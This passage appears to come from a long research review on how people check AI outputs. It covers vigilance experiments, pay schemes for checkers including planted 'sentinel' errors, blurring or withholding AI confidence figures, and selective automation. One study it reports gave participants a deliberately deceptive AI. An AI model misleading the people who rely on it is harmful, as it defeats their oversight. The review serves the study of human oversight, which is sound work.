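Having an AI also doesn't always reduce the time people spend looking. *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* compared how experts examined dental X-rays with and without AI. They looked at the X-ray itself for about 54 seconds with AI and 49 seconds without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With AI, they also spent about three more seconds looking at the software's interface.

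In programming, people can put in effort and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. Participants were often very confident while missing the hidden defects. Some ran general checks that couldn't reveal the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misunderstood it. A bonus for checking wouldn't necessarily have helped them. The experiment also suggests why a better AI might be harder to supervise if its developers fix the visible failures first.

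Telling programmers that an AI wrote some code can make them look at it for longer. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-written. Practitioners spent up to 60% more time looking at a complex passage when it had this label. Judging by how far their eyes jumped between points, they scanned it as thoroughly as unlabelled code.

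The practitioners may have spent the extra time because they trusted an AI less than a human programmer, which would fit the idea that people look harder when they expect more mistakes. But the label also contained the instructions supposedly given to the AI, and 14 of the 32 used these in their review. The researchers told participants that they wouldn't assess their performance, and didn't measure whether the extra attention caught more faults.

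Attention can also move from one part of a job to another. Khojah and colleagues cite an experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers who thought a machine had written a code change looked less at the code and more at its tests. Measuring only the time spent reading the code could make this shift look like less effort.

People answering questions about videos seem to have checked more when their AI became unreliable. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), some participants had a helpful AI and others faced a deceptive one in the third round. With short videos, those with the deceptive AI took 1.5% longer than people with no AI. With long videos, they were still 24.1% faster than people with no AI, but they saved less time than with helpful AI. The paper suggests that some of them became suspicious and took time to verify its answers. But an AI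 that tries to mislead people is an extreme form of imperfection, and a principal could hardly supply one to keep staff alert.

### A large experiment with no effect

In the largest of these experiments, workers barely responded to an AI's early mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the answers themselves. Each worker saw ten tables, and the first three answers were all right for half the workers and all wrong for the other half.

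The remaining seven tables were the same for everyone, and the AI was wrong on four of them. Workers who had just seen three wrong answers were no better at catching these later mistakes than workers who had seen three right ones. Joint accuracy across the experiment was about 67%, compared with 43% for someone who approved everything.

This result casts doubt on plans to keep people alert by letting an AI fail, but it doesn't rule out an effect. Three cases may be too few to change what people believe, and workers may not have realised that the early answers were wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers already had firm opinions about AI or judged each answer separately. The data partly support the first explanation, since workers with less favourable views of AI caught more of its mistakes, though they also rejected more of its correct answers.

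Effort may not have been the main constraint. The workers noticed 82% of misspelled or invented figures, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules to recognise. Workers who took longer were barely more accurate before adjustment, but the relationship was positive after the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics.

Workers showed some sign of avoiding work. When they had to supply the right figure after rejecting an answer, they rejected fewer answers. They missed more of the AI's mistakes but wrongly rejected fewer correct answers, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% instead of 66%.

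### How firm is the evidence?

It is fairly well established that people can become less watchful when they expect an aid to be reliable. Bowden and colleagues' result supports this, as do the recruiters' times and the fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident. The effect seems more likely when people are busy with something else and know how reliable the aid is, but it isn't universal. Beck and colleagues found no effect of early mistakes, and people who watched displays of different reliability divided their attention almost equally. Nobody has measured how much effort falls for a given rise in accuracy across enough kinds of work to give employers a useful estimate.

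The evidence that joint accuracy falls is much weaker. Many experiments show people missing a large or growing share of an aid's mistakes, but that can happen while the total number of mistakes falls. None of the experiments in this section clearly shows that making an AI more accurate led to worse final decisions. A fall in joint accuracy is most plausible when the improvement is small or the remaining mistakes are much harder to notice.

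There is hardly any evidence that a principal would do better with a worse AI. The recruiter experiment compared the two directly, but the weaker AI's advantage was small and uncertain. A stronger test would describe both AIs in the same style. It would also add a group that gets the better AI with a clear warning about its likely mistakes, since the warning might make people just as vigilant without the weaker AI's additional errors.

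## Can people who check a reliable AI be paid to stay alert?

If people relax because checking earns them too little, a firm could keep its better AI and pay them more to check. In a 2025 working paper, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When mistakes are rare, workers have few chances to earn a reward by catching one, so the firm has to pay more for each catch.

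In the model from Yin and colleagues used earlier to compare AIs A and B, the reward needed to keep a worker alert doubles each time the AI's error rate halves. Catching a share e of the AI's mistakes costs the worker e²/2 in effort. If the worker earns R for each correct output and the AI's error rate is p, the worker chooses e = Rp. In the earlier example R was $4, so the worker caught a share 4p of the mistakes. To get the worker to catch half of them, the firm has to set R at 0.5/p.

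| The AI is wrong | Reward per correct output | Expected pay per output | What the effort costs the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 5 | 4.75 | 0.125 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.125 |

Almost all of this money rewards the worker for outputs the AI got right. In the last row, a worker who approved everything without looking would still collect the reward 999 times in 1,000.

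Random spot checks don't help. If the firm checks only a tenth of the outputs, it has to pay ten times as much for each correct one it checks. Making the work easier helps, and Wharton reports Cachon's advice that anything that speeds up inspection will improve results. If the work took half the effort, the rewards in the table would halve but still grow tenfold from one row to the next.

### How general is the problem?

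Yin and colleagues prove that if workers earn a fixed reward per correct output, expected pay has to grow at least in proportion to 1/p. They also consider more complicated rules, such as bonuses for overall accuracy or for agreeing with other workers. Under these rules, their lower limit on expected pay for a worker who values every dollar equally grows with log(1/p), so each tenfold improvement in the AI raises that limit by a fixed amount.

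Both results assume that pay can't be negative. Suppose the firm could pay 0.375 for every output and fine the worker 500 for each mistake the worker misses. With an AI that is wrong 0.1% of the time, the worker would again choose to catch half the mistakes and would pay the fine about once in 2,000 outputs. After fines, the firm would pay an average of only 0.125 per output, exactly enough to compensate the worker for the effort. But few people would take a job where one missed mistake could cancel the pay for more than 1,000 outputs.

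Yin and colleagues present their second result as covering any payment rule based on accuracy, but it holds only if the firm limits how many outputs it judges together. Suppose, with the same AI, the firm pays a single bonus of 824 if all 1,000 outputs in a batch are right. The worker's best choice is still to catch half the mistakes, which wins the bonus about 61% of the time. Average pay is then 0.50 per output instead of 500. If the firm makes its batches ten times larger whenever the AI's error rate falls tenfold, pay per output doesn't rise.

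To pay a bonus for perfect batches, the firm has to find out whether all 1,000 outputs were right, which could cost far more than the bonus. And once a worker learns that they have missed a mistake, the bonus gives them no reason to check the rest.

### Three ways firms might respond

According to Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, rational leaders may respond to oversight that gets too expensive by limiting or delaying their use of advanced AI, relying entirely on the AI and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

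Yin and colleagues' formulas can produce all three. Suppose the firm pays a fixed reward per correct output, a mistake that gets through costs it 1,000, and doing the work correctly without AI costs 15 per output. The reward that makes the worker catch every mistake is 1/p. With these numbers, partial checking is never the cheapest choice.

| The AI is wrong | Cost per output with full checking | Cost per output with the AI alone |
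|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 10 | 100 |
| 3% | 33 | 30 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 5 |

A firm choosing between the 10% AI and the 3% AI would pick the 10% one, despite its being less reliable, because using it costs 10 per output instead of 30. If only the 3% AI were available, the firm would do better to work without AI, which costs 15 per output. If it could get the 0.5% AI, it would stop paying for checking and accept the mistakes.

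The firm turns down the better AI here only because its way of paying for checking is so expensive, and it would gain more by changing what it pays for.

### Knowing where the AI is weak

Bastani and Cachon suggest AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and predictably weak on others, so that people know when to check its work. This could save firms a lot of money. Suppose an AI is wrong on 1% of all outputs. If the mistakes could be anywhere, the firm has to pay about 50 per output for the worker to catch half of them. If the mistakes all fall within a recognisable tenth of the outputs, the AI is wrong on 10% of that tenth. The firm can then pay 5 for each correct output in that tenth and nothing extra for the rest. The worker still catches half the mistakes, but the firm pays less than 0.50 per output on average across all outputs.

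Such an AI isn't deliberately imperfect, because its standalone accuracy is the same in both cases. But people have to recognise its weak spots and act on what they know. Cachon describes knowing when to let the AI handle a task as a separate skill from reviewing or correcting its work. People may not adjust on their own, since participants in Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues' experiment watched the more and less reliable displays about equally.

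### Planting mistakes

Yin and colleagues propose a remedy that works even if nobody knows where the AI will fail. The firm inserts wrong answers into a small share of the AI's output and pays the worker a bonus for each one corrected. Yin and colleagues call the outputs with planted errors sentinel tasks. The worker knows the size of the bonus and how common sentinel tasks are, but not which outputs they are.

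If the firm plants errors in a share ρ of outputs and pays b for each one caught, the worker chooses e = ρb. With planted errors in 5% of outputs and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The worker then catches half the planted errors, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per output. The AI's own error rate doesn't appear in either calculation, so both figures are the same whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%.

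Ordinary test questions wouldn't have this effect. Firms that pay for data labelling often mix in items whose answers they already know, but a good AI gets most of those right, so workers can pass the test by copying it.

In the example with three AIs, the worker would check everything if the firm planted errors in 5% of outputs and paid a bonus of 20 for each one caught. This would cost the firm 1 per output with any of the three AIs, plus the expense of making and removing the planted errors, so the firm would no longer have a reason to prefer the 10% AI.

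Planted errors therefore give workers the reason to stay alert that a lower-quality AI is supposed to give, without making the AI itself less accurate. With planted errors, an AI that is right 99.9% of the time looks about 95% accurate to the worker. But the firm knows which errors it planted and can correct them before anyone relies on the output.

The method has drawbacks that the model leaves out. With the AI that is right 99.9% of the time, the worker would catch about 53 planted errors for every real one. Someone who keeps finding errors may start to doubt correct answers, but the model assumes that a worker never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Catching half the real mistakes fixes one output in 2,000. If the worker's suspicion spoiled one correct output in 1,000, the checking would do twice as much harm as good. Bainbridge objected that artificial computer failures would lead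 to a loss of trust, and planted errors could have the same effect.

Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data. It cost roughly 80% less than the alternatives on the survey data, and 70% less on the protein data, to estimate an average or an odds ratio with the same precision. But these calculations assumed that workers respond to bonuses exactly as in the model, so they don't show how real checkers would behave.

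### Can checkers recognise the planted errors?

If workers can easily tell planted errors from real ones, they can collect the bonuses and let the real ones through. Yin and colleagues describe two ways to plant errors. The firm can alter correct AI answers, which is easy on a large scale but may produce mistakes the AI would never make, or it can reuse real mistakes that people corrected in the past. They argue that a worker would generally have to check an answer to find out that it was planted, especially if it was once a real mistake. They suggest mixing the two kinds.

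Workers can exploit planted errors without recognising them as planted, though, if those errors are easier to find than the AI's other mistakes. The firm's collection of past mistakes leaves out the ones nobody noticed. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, for example, workers caught wrong figures far more often than misapplied reporting rules. If a firm planted only wrong figures, its workers could earn most of the bonuses without learning the rules. The collection also goes out of date when a new version of the AI stops making the old mistakes.

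Airport security already uses a similar method. Software called threat image projection adds pictures of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of real luggage, then notifies the screener that the threat was artificial. This gives screeners practice and lets managers score them even though real targets almost never turn up. But a high score shows only that a screener is good at finding projected threats. Real bombs are so rare that an airport can hardly test whether the same screener would find one.

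Becker and colleagues' laboratory searches provide a cleaner test, because the experimenters knew where all the targets were. The extra trials helped students find more of the rare targets, apparently by drawing their eyes to similar shapes rather than by making them inspect more items. This suggests that checkers could learn what to look for from planted errors without becoming more thorough, in which case planted errors would be much less useful against a new kind of mistake.

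### Is vigilance worth buying?

So far the firm has wanted the worker to keep catching half the mistakes, however rare they become, but this is often a bad aim. If each missed mistake costs L, an extra unit of effort saves pL on average and costs the worker e. The efficient effort is therefore pL, up to the maximum of 1.

| The AI is wrong | Efficient effort if a missed mistake costs 5 | If it costs 50 | If it costs 500 |
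|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Suppose a missed mistake costs 50. When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, efficient effort falls from 1 to 0.05. Staff who almost stopped checking would then be doing nearly the right thing, though their manager might think something had gone wrong. Keeping their effort at 0.5 would cost them 0.125 per output and prevent expected losses of only 0.025.

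This makes the paradox look less alarming. The rewards that hold effort at 0.5, which are 5, 50 and 500, equal the losses at which that effort is efficient. A firm would want people to check a 99.9% accurate AI with an effort of 0.5 only if a missed mistake caused a loss of about 500. For routine work, it can let people check less carefully. The problem remains for rare mistakes that cause very large losses, such as a missed cancer or a payment of millions to the wrong account.

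Even with planted errors, a firm would pay for too little checking. The expected bonus is ρb × e, which equals e², while the effort costs the worker only half of that. Unless the firm can cut the worker's other pay by the difference, its most profitable choice is an effort of pL/2, half the efficient level. It will pay for even less checking if patients or customers bear part of L.

All of this assumes that a bonus can buy attention, which is doubtful for lapses such as mind wandering.

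### Paying for the checking itself

A firm could also reward checking itself, whether or not it finds a mistake. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this for firms that can observe how much people check. In its example, the reward makes up for 20% of the worker's effort in checking. More workers then check the AI's output instead of passing it on, and fewer of them produce worse work because of AI. The effect is strongest for people who are moderately good at catching mistakes but have little reason of their own to try.

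It is hard to pay people for staying alert because alertness is hard to observe. A firm can usually record how long someone spends on a case or which pages they open, but people can spend the time and open the pages without being attentive, as Bainbridge noted of operators who keep a log.

Holstein and colleagues tested a reward of this sort with 180 online participants. Their inequality includes an effort term that makes people more likely to accept the AI's advice. In theory, a bonus for solving a case correctly without the AI can cancel that term. The bonus must equal what avoiding the effort is worth to the person, divided by their chance of being right. If avoiding the effort is worth 1 and the person is right 90% of the time, the bonus is 1.11. The person then accepts the AI's answer only when the AI is at least as likely to be right as they are.

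Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each, they saw the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence, and either accepted the answer or went to another screen to choose from 16 categories. One group earned 6p per correct answer. A second earned 3p per correct answer, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the photograph themselves. A third, with a targeted bonus, earned 3p per correct answer, plus 6p for solving a photograph themselves when the AI's confidence was low. The maximum in each group was £1.80.

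| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Chose to solve alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

The bonus on every photograph backfired. People stopped pressing "accept", but many went to the next screen and entered the AI's answer there. Some of those who gave the same answer as the AI had surely worked it out for themselves. Others told the researchers that they skipped "accept" for the money even when they agreed with the AI, so the firm would have paid them for an extra click without getting the independent thought it wanted.

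The targeted bonus did better, apparently because it directed effort to the photographs where people tend to beat the AI. On those photographs, participants with this bonus were right 57.3% of the time, compared with 49.9% for those with no bonus. Participants with the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental workload, which may partly explain why they completed fewer photographs.

The overall differences in accuracy are much less certain than Holstein and colleagues suggest. They report p-values below 0.001 for both bonuses, but the differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, differences that small would normally give a p-value of around 0.6. They weighted some participants more than others, and their test may have treated those weights as additional people. The change in how often people accepted the AI's answer is so large that this possible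 error doesn't cast doubt on it.

A firm would care about speed as well as accuracy. Multiplying photographs completed by the share correct gives about 16.3 right answers per person with no bonus, 17.0 with the bonus on every photograph and 15.4 with the targeted one. The targeted bonus improved accuracy, but it is the worst of the three options if the firm needs as many correct answers as possible in five minutes. It makes more sense where every case has to be decided and a wrong answer is much worse than a few extra seconds of work.

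### When an AI makes it easier to do an adequate job

In the models so far, an AI weakens incentives by making fewer mistakes. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) describe another way in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, a discussion paper from the labour-economics institute IZA. They assume that AI makes all work easier, but adequate work more so than excellent work. For example, a chatbot can write a passable report in seconds, but making sure that the report is right still takes an afternoon.

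In their model, high effort always produces a good result and low effort produces one with probability q. The firm can see the result but not the effort, and can't pay less than nothing. It therefore pays a wage only for a good result. If high effort costs the worker c_H and low effort costs c_L, the worker makes a high effort only if the wage is at least

(c_H − c_L) / (1 − q)

The wage depends on the gap between the cost of high effort, c_H, and the cost of low effort, c_L. If an AI lowers c_L more than c_H, the gap widens and the firm has to pay more for high effort, even though high effort has become easier.

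Suppose a good result is worth 20 to the firm, low effort produces one 80% of the time, and the worker has no other way to earn a living.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of high effort to the worker | 3 | 2.9 |
| Cost of low effort to the worker | 2 | 1.5 |
| Wage needed for high effort | 5 | 7 |
| Firm's profit from a high-effort job | 15 | 13 |
| Firm's profit from a low-effort job | 14 | 14.5 |

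Without AI, the firm offers the high-effort job. It makes a profit of 15, and the worker is 2 better off than without the job. AI makes both the high-effort and low-effort jobs easier, but it also leads the firm to switch to the low-effort job and pay just enough to compensate the worker for the effort. The firm's profit falls to 14.5 and the worker's gain falls to zero, so both are worse off with AI.

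Declining to buy the AI may not solve the firm's problem. If the firm keeps paying 5 and the worker starts using an AI privately, the worker gets 2.5 on average from low effort and 2.1 from high effort. Fahn and colleagues find that workers who can adopt AI on their own will do so even when both sides end up worse off.

Planted errors would address this problem only in jobs that consist of checking. In other jobs, the firm's choice in this model depends on how well the worker could do elsewhere. In the example, if the worker had an alternative worth 2, either job would have to give the worker at least that much. The high-effort job would still bring the firm 13, because its wage of 7 already leaves the worker better off than the alternative would. The low-effort job would bring only 12.5, so the firm would keep the high-effort job. Fahn and colleagues conclude that policies that improve workers'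 alternatives can raise total output as well as wages. They also warn that the process can reinforce itself, because firms advertise fewer vacancies when good jobs become less profitable, and fewer vacancies leave workers with worse alternatives.

The assumption about costs is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Fahn and colleagues base it on studies in which AI speeds up the early stages of work and helps weaker workers most. An AI that made careful checking much easier, for instance by linking each claim to its source, could narrow the gap and reduce the pay needed to motivate high effort.

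## Should the AI hide what it knows, or decide the easy cases itself?

A firm can also keep pay the same and change what staff see. If staff relax when they learn that the AI is 90% sure, the firm could keep the same AI and show them a vaguer figure, or none. Or it could use selective automation, letting the AI decide the cases where it is 90% sure and giving staff only the others.

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues, who ran the fact-checking experiment mentioned earlier, developed a method for choosing between these options. It is mainly for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a statement is true. For each case, the AI gives a probability x that the answer is yes. These probabilities have to be calibrated, so that when the AI gives 70%, for example, the answer is yes in 70% of those cases.

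The method needs only one fact about people, V(x), which is how often they decide correctly when they see the prediction x. A firm can estimate V by showing staff the AI's exact predictions and recording how often the staff decide correctly at each value of x. V already reflects how hard people work, what they know and how much they trust the AI, so the firm doesn't have to measure these separately.

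### When blurring helps

The firm blurs a prediction by showing the same figure for cases that the AI can tell apart. Suppose the AI gives a 50% chance of yes in half the cases and 90% in the other half. The firm could show 70% every time and still be calibrated, because the answer is yes in 70% of cases overall. Blurring improves accuracy if V(0.7) is higher than the average of V(0.5) and V(0.9).

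For example, suppose someone earns 1 for each correct answer and, like the recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model, checks only when their chance of being wrong without checking is greater than the cost of checking, c.

| Cost of checking, c | Right when shown 50% | Right when shown 70% | Right when shown 90% | Accuracy with exact predictions | Accuracy with "70%" every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% (checks) | 100% (checks) | 90% (doesn't check) | 95% | 100% |
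| 0.35 | 100% (checks) | 70% (doesn't check) | 90% (doesn't check) | 95% | 70% |

Blurring makes the person check every case when c is 0.25 but none when c is 0.35, because 70% is then reassuring enough. A firm that slightly underestimated how much its staff dislike checking could therefore lose 25 percentage points when it expected to gain five.

In the first row, blurring adds five correct answers per 100 cases, but the person has to make 50 more checks, which together take 12.5 units of effort. Once that effort is counted, blurring is worthwhile only if the firm values a correct answer more than 2.5 times as much as the person does.

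In general, whether to blur the predictions depends on the shape of V. If V is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the curve, the firm should show the exact predictions. If part of the curve rises above such a line, as in the first row, blurring can help. This assumes that people who see "70%" do equally well whether the AI gave 70% every time or a mixture of 50% and 90%.

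Blurring the AI's information can also help when effort isn't the problem. Agarwal and colleagues describe a study by Dreyfuss and Hoong in which people knew nothing that the AI didn't. A yes-or-no recommendation led to better decisions than the exact probability, though letting the AI decide would have been better still. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (2026) models regional managers who use an assistant to coordinate their plans. Knowing exactly what a colleague prefers can lead a manager to accommodate a goal the firm doesn't share, so the firm sometimes gains by blurring that information. But if managers have to agree to use the assistant, they may refuse the version that is best for the firm.

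### When the AI should decide

An AI that decides by itself is right with probability x if it answers yes and 1 − x if it answers no. If the larger of these exceeds V(x), the firm gets better results by letting the AI decide.

That can't happen with people who use the prediction sensibly, because they could always copy the AI. Selective automation therefore improves accuracy only when people give the AI too little weight, though it can save time either way. Whether people underweight the AI matters most when they have information the AI lacks. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) studies this situation and describes people's weighting of advice as naive.

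### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 people, chosen to resemble the US adult population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For every statement, they saw a calibrated prediction from GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. GPT-4o had no internet access, but participants could look things up. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy improved their chance of winning another $20.

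The researchers measured effort by how long people took, whether they clicked a link to a Google search, and whether they said they had used an outside source.

People who saw the AI's predictions were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But the people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone would have done no better than chance. When the AI gave less than 33% or more than 69%, people were right less often than the AI.

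People put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Even so, V was approximately convex, so the researchers predicted that the best policy would let the AI decide cases where its prediction was below 33% or above 69%, and show people its exact prediction in the rest.

In September 2024, the researchers tested this policy and four others on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each policy, in random order. They had committed to this design the month before, in an amendment to their plan for *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). Human time in the table is averaged over all statements, with those the AI decided counted as zero.

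| Policy | Accuracy expected from the first stage | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, with no prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three figures (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest with no prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |
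| AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest with the exact prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |

Compared with showing people every prediction and letting them decide, the best policy raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and cut human time by more than half. Almost all of the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people. Showing people the predictions for their share of the cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). It also added four seconds per statement, partly because this policy gives people a wider range of cases. If the 0.2-point gain is real, each extra correct answer took about 33 minutes of work.

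When people decided the uncertain cases without seeing the AI's predictions, accuracy was 1.4 percentage points higher than with the AI alone, and each extra correct answer took about 19 minutes of human work. That might be worthwhile for a newspaper worried about libel but not for a website checking millions of posts.

The three-level display did as well as the exact prediction, so a firm that wants simpler screens may lose little by using it. But it didn't make people work harder. They took almost exactly as long with it as with the exact prediction.

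### How much did crowding out cost?

When people decided every case, those who saw the exact prediction took 8% less time than those who saw none. They were also 9% less likely to use an outside source and 11% less likely to click on the search link. They mostly saved effort where the AI was confident, taking about seven seconds less per statement when it gave a probability above 75% and about one second less when it gave one between 25% and 75%.

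Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how much worse people's own information became as a result. Used without the AI's prediction, that information would have led to the right answer only 0.1 points less often overall, and 2.7 points less often on statements to which the AI gave less than 25%. The estimates rely on strong assumptions, such as everyone combining their own information with the AI's in the same way, but they suggest that people mostly cut back on effort that was yielding little useful information.

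The researchers then calculated that an ideal rule for combining each person's final estimate with the AI's prediction would be right 75.3% of the time. The best policy they tested was right 74.9% of the time, so a better way of combining estimates and predictions could add little on this task.

### A noisier AI is a blurred AI

A principal could weaken an AI by adding random noise to its predictions. Once people know how accurate the noisier AI is, they learn less from a confident prediction, so the calibrated figures move towards the average. In the earlier example, enough noise would turn both the 50% and the 90% predictions into 70%. Adding noise then has the same effect as blurring the better AI's predictions, so the same test applies. If V is convex, as it seemed to be in the experiment, weakening the AI this way lowers joint accuracy even if people work harder.

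If V isn't convex, blurring the predictions might help, but the principal can do that without a worse AI by showing people what a noisier AI would have shown them. The exact predictions are then still available for other uses, such as choosing which cases to automate.

A worse AI does have the advantage that a manager can't be tempted to use predictions they don't have. If staff suspect that their manager will look at the exact prediction and overrule them, they have less reason to check, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. The argument against a worse AI also covers only added noise, so it doesn't rule out an AI biased against what the worker wants, or a weaker AI that knows different things from the staff.

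Agarwal and colleagues interpret Dell'Acqua's recruiter experiment as a case where V isn't convex, but its results are too uncertain to establish this.

Selective automation can also give people a reason to stay alert. Under the best policy in the fact-checking experiment, people received only cases on which the AI alone would have been wrong at least 31% of the time. The clerk who has to check 100 invoices to find one error has no such incentive. Weakening the AI would also give people more mistakes to find, but the firm would lose accuracy on the cases the AI could have decided well.

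A firm might instead exaggerate the AI's confidence because people gave its predictions too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of showing 100% whenever the true figure was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less. If people took these figures at face value, accuracy would be 74.7%. Once they learned to correct for the exaggeration, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% expected from showing the true figures.

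### What a newer AI changes

Because V describes people, not the AI, the researchers could estimate the effect of a better AI without recruiting anyone. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, web access and had it make new predictions for 5,000 of the statements.

| | AI alone | People decide everything and see exact predictions | Best policy | Share of cases people decide under the best policy |
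|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

If people made every decision, the newer AI would raise joint accuracy by about nine points, despite giving them more reason to relax. But they would still do worse than the AI alone. Under the best policy, people would decide about one case in seven and improve the results by less than half a point, because they would be only slightly better than the AI in most of those cases.

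These figures are based on the assumption that people would respond to a prediction of, say, 60% from GPT-5.6 Sol just as they did to 60% from GPT-4o. GPT-5.6 Sol is probably more accurate than the table shows. In 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes that the researchers examined, the database's own answer was wrong or ambiguous.

### Where the result may not carry over

The AI's stated confidence has to match how often it is right. Agarwal and colleagues could calibrate GPT-4o because they had the answers to almost 42,000 statements, and many firms have no comparable data. Suppose an AI reports 95% confidence in cases where it is right only 80% of the time, and staff who see its predictions are right in 85% of those cases. A firm that trusts the 95% figure will let the AI decide and lose five percentage points of accuracy.

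Calibration can also go out of date. A fact-checking AI might be reliable until a new kind of hoax appears, then give wrong answers about it with high confidence. Agarwal and colleagues note that a firm can recalibrate when cases change slowly, but it needs recent cases with known answers. Automation makes these harder to get, because nobody looks at the cases the AI decides. The firm would have to keep sending a random sample of them to people, who would again struggle to stay alert because mistakes are rare.

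Accuracy is also the wrong goal when some mistakes are much worse than others. Imagine 1,000 security alerts that an AI rates 98% likely to be harmless, of which 20 are real attacks. If the AI dismisses them all, it is right 98% of the time. If people review them instead, they might catch 12 of the attacks but raise false alarms over 50 harmless alerts, and so be right only 94.2% of the time. Ignoring the time they spend, people are still the better choice if missing an attack is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm.

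A firm can allow for this by defining V as the average loss instead of the share of correct answers. The method still works, but the firm then has to know how often people catch attacks at each level of the AI's confidence. Where the AI is most confident, there are very few attacks to learn this from.

The participants may not resemble a firm's staff either. They were amateurs who judged politically neutral statements in a single session and learned the right answer after each one. They overrated their own information, whereas an earlier study by some of the same researchers found that professional radiologists mainly underrated the AI's information. In the radiology study, withholding the AI's prediction improved accuracy in some cases.

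People also did better without the AI than the method predicted (68.9% instead of 67.3%), probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for people. The more closely people's information resembles the AI's, the less the method's central assumption holds, and the more a firm should test a policy before relying on it.

With more than two possible answers, the prediction becomes a list of probabilities, and V depends on all of them. A firm choosing among ten categories would therefore need much more data to estimate V. Open-ended work, such as writing a report, may have no fixed set of answers for an AI to assign probabilities to.

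### Withholding a forecast

A firm also has to decide how much of an AI's prediction to show managers when the prediction is a number, such as a sales forecast, rather than a yes or no. Lu and Tomlin (2025) consider withholding the AI's forecast so that managers keep putting effort into their own forecasts.

A simple calculation shows what a firm might gain. Suppose an AI's forecasts of a bakery's daily sales have a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 loaves, and a manager who works at it can produce forecasts with a typical error of 15. A manager who sees the AI's forecast copies it, so the firm is left with an error of 10. If the firm withholds the forecast and the two sets of errors are unrelated, it can combine them with an error of

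1 / √(1/10² + 1/15²) ≈ 8.3 loaves

The best combination gives the manager's forecast a weight of about 31%, even though that forecast is worse than the AI's. But the gain depends heavily on the manager knowing something the AI doesn't. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best combination has a typical error of 9.8 loaves, and the gain is hardly worth the manager's time. A manager who knows the firm will give their forecast little weight might also exaggerate it to have more influence.

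Evidence from a bakery business doesn't favour withholding the AI's advice. *Exploring the synergies in human-AI hybrids* (Fahse and Schmitt, 2023) analysed more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions over 69 months, during which the business introduced an AI system. Managers quickly came to rely on the AI's forecasts, and forecast errors fell. When managers overrode the AI, they generally made the forecasts worse. This doesn't show how well they would have forecast without seeing the AI's figures. A firm could find out by withholding those figures in a few randomly chosen shops.

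## Can people be made to think first, without a worse AI?

In a decide-first workflow, the worker studies the case and records an answer before seeing the AI's, then either keeps that answer or changes it. A firm that wants managers to keep making their own forecasts can use this workflow and still make the AI as accurate as it can.

If workers record their own forecast before seeing the AI's, the firm may learn what they thought independently. When a manager has already seen the AI's forecast of 200 loaves and writes down 198, the firm can't tell whether the manager agrees or has copied it. A forecast recorded beforehand is separate evidence, and the firm can combine it with the AI's even if the manager then defers to the AI.

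Answering first may also protect people from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer they see. A radiologist who reads "fracture likely" before looking at an X-ray may see a fracture in a faint line they would otherwise ignore. Someone who answers first can't anchor on the AI's answer, though they may anchor on their own first impression.

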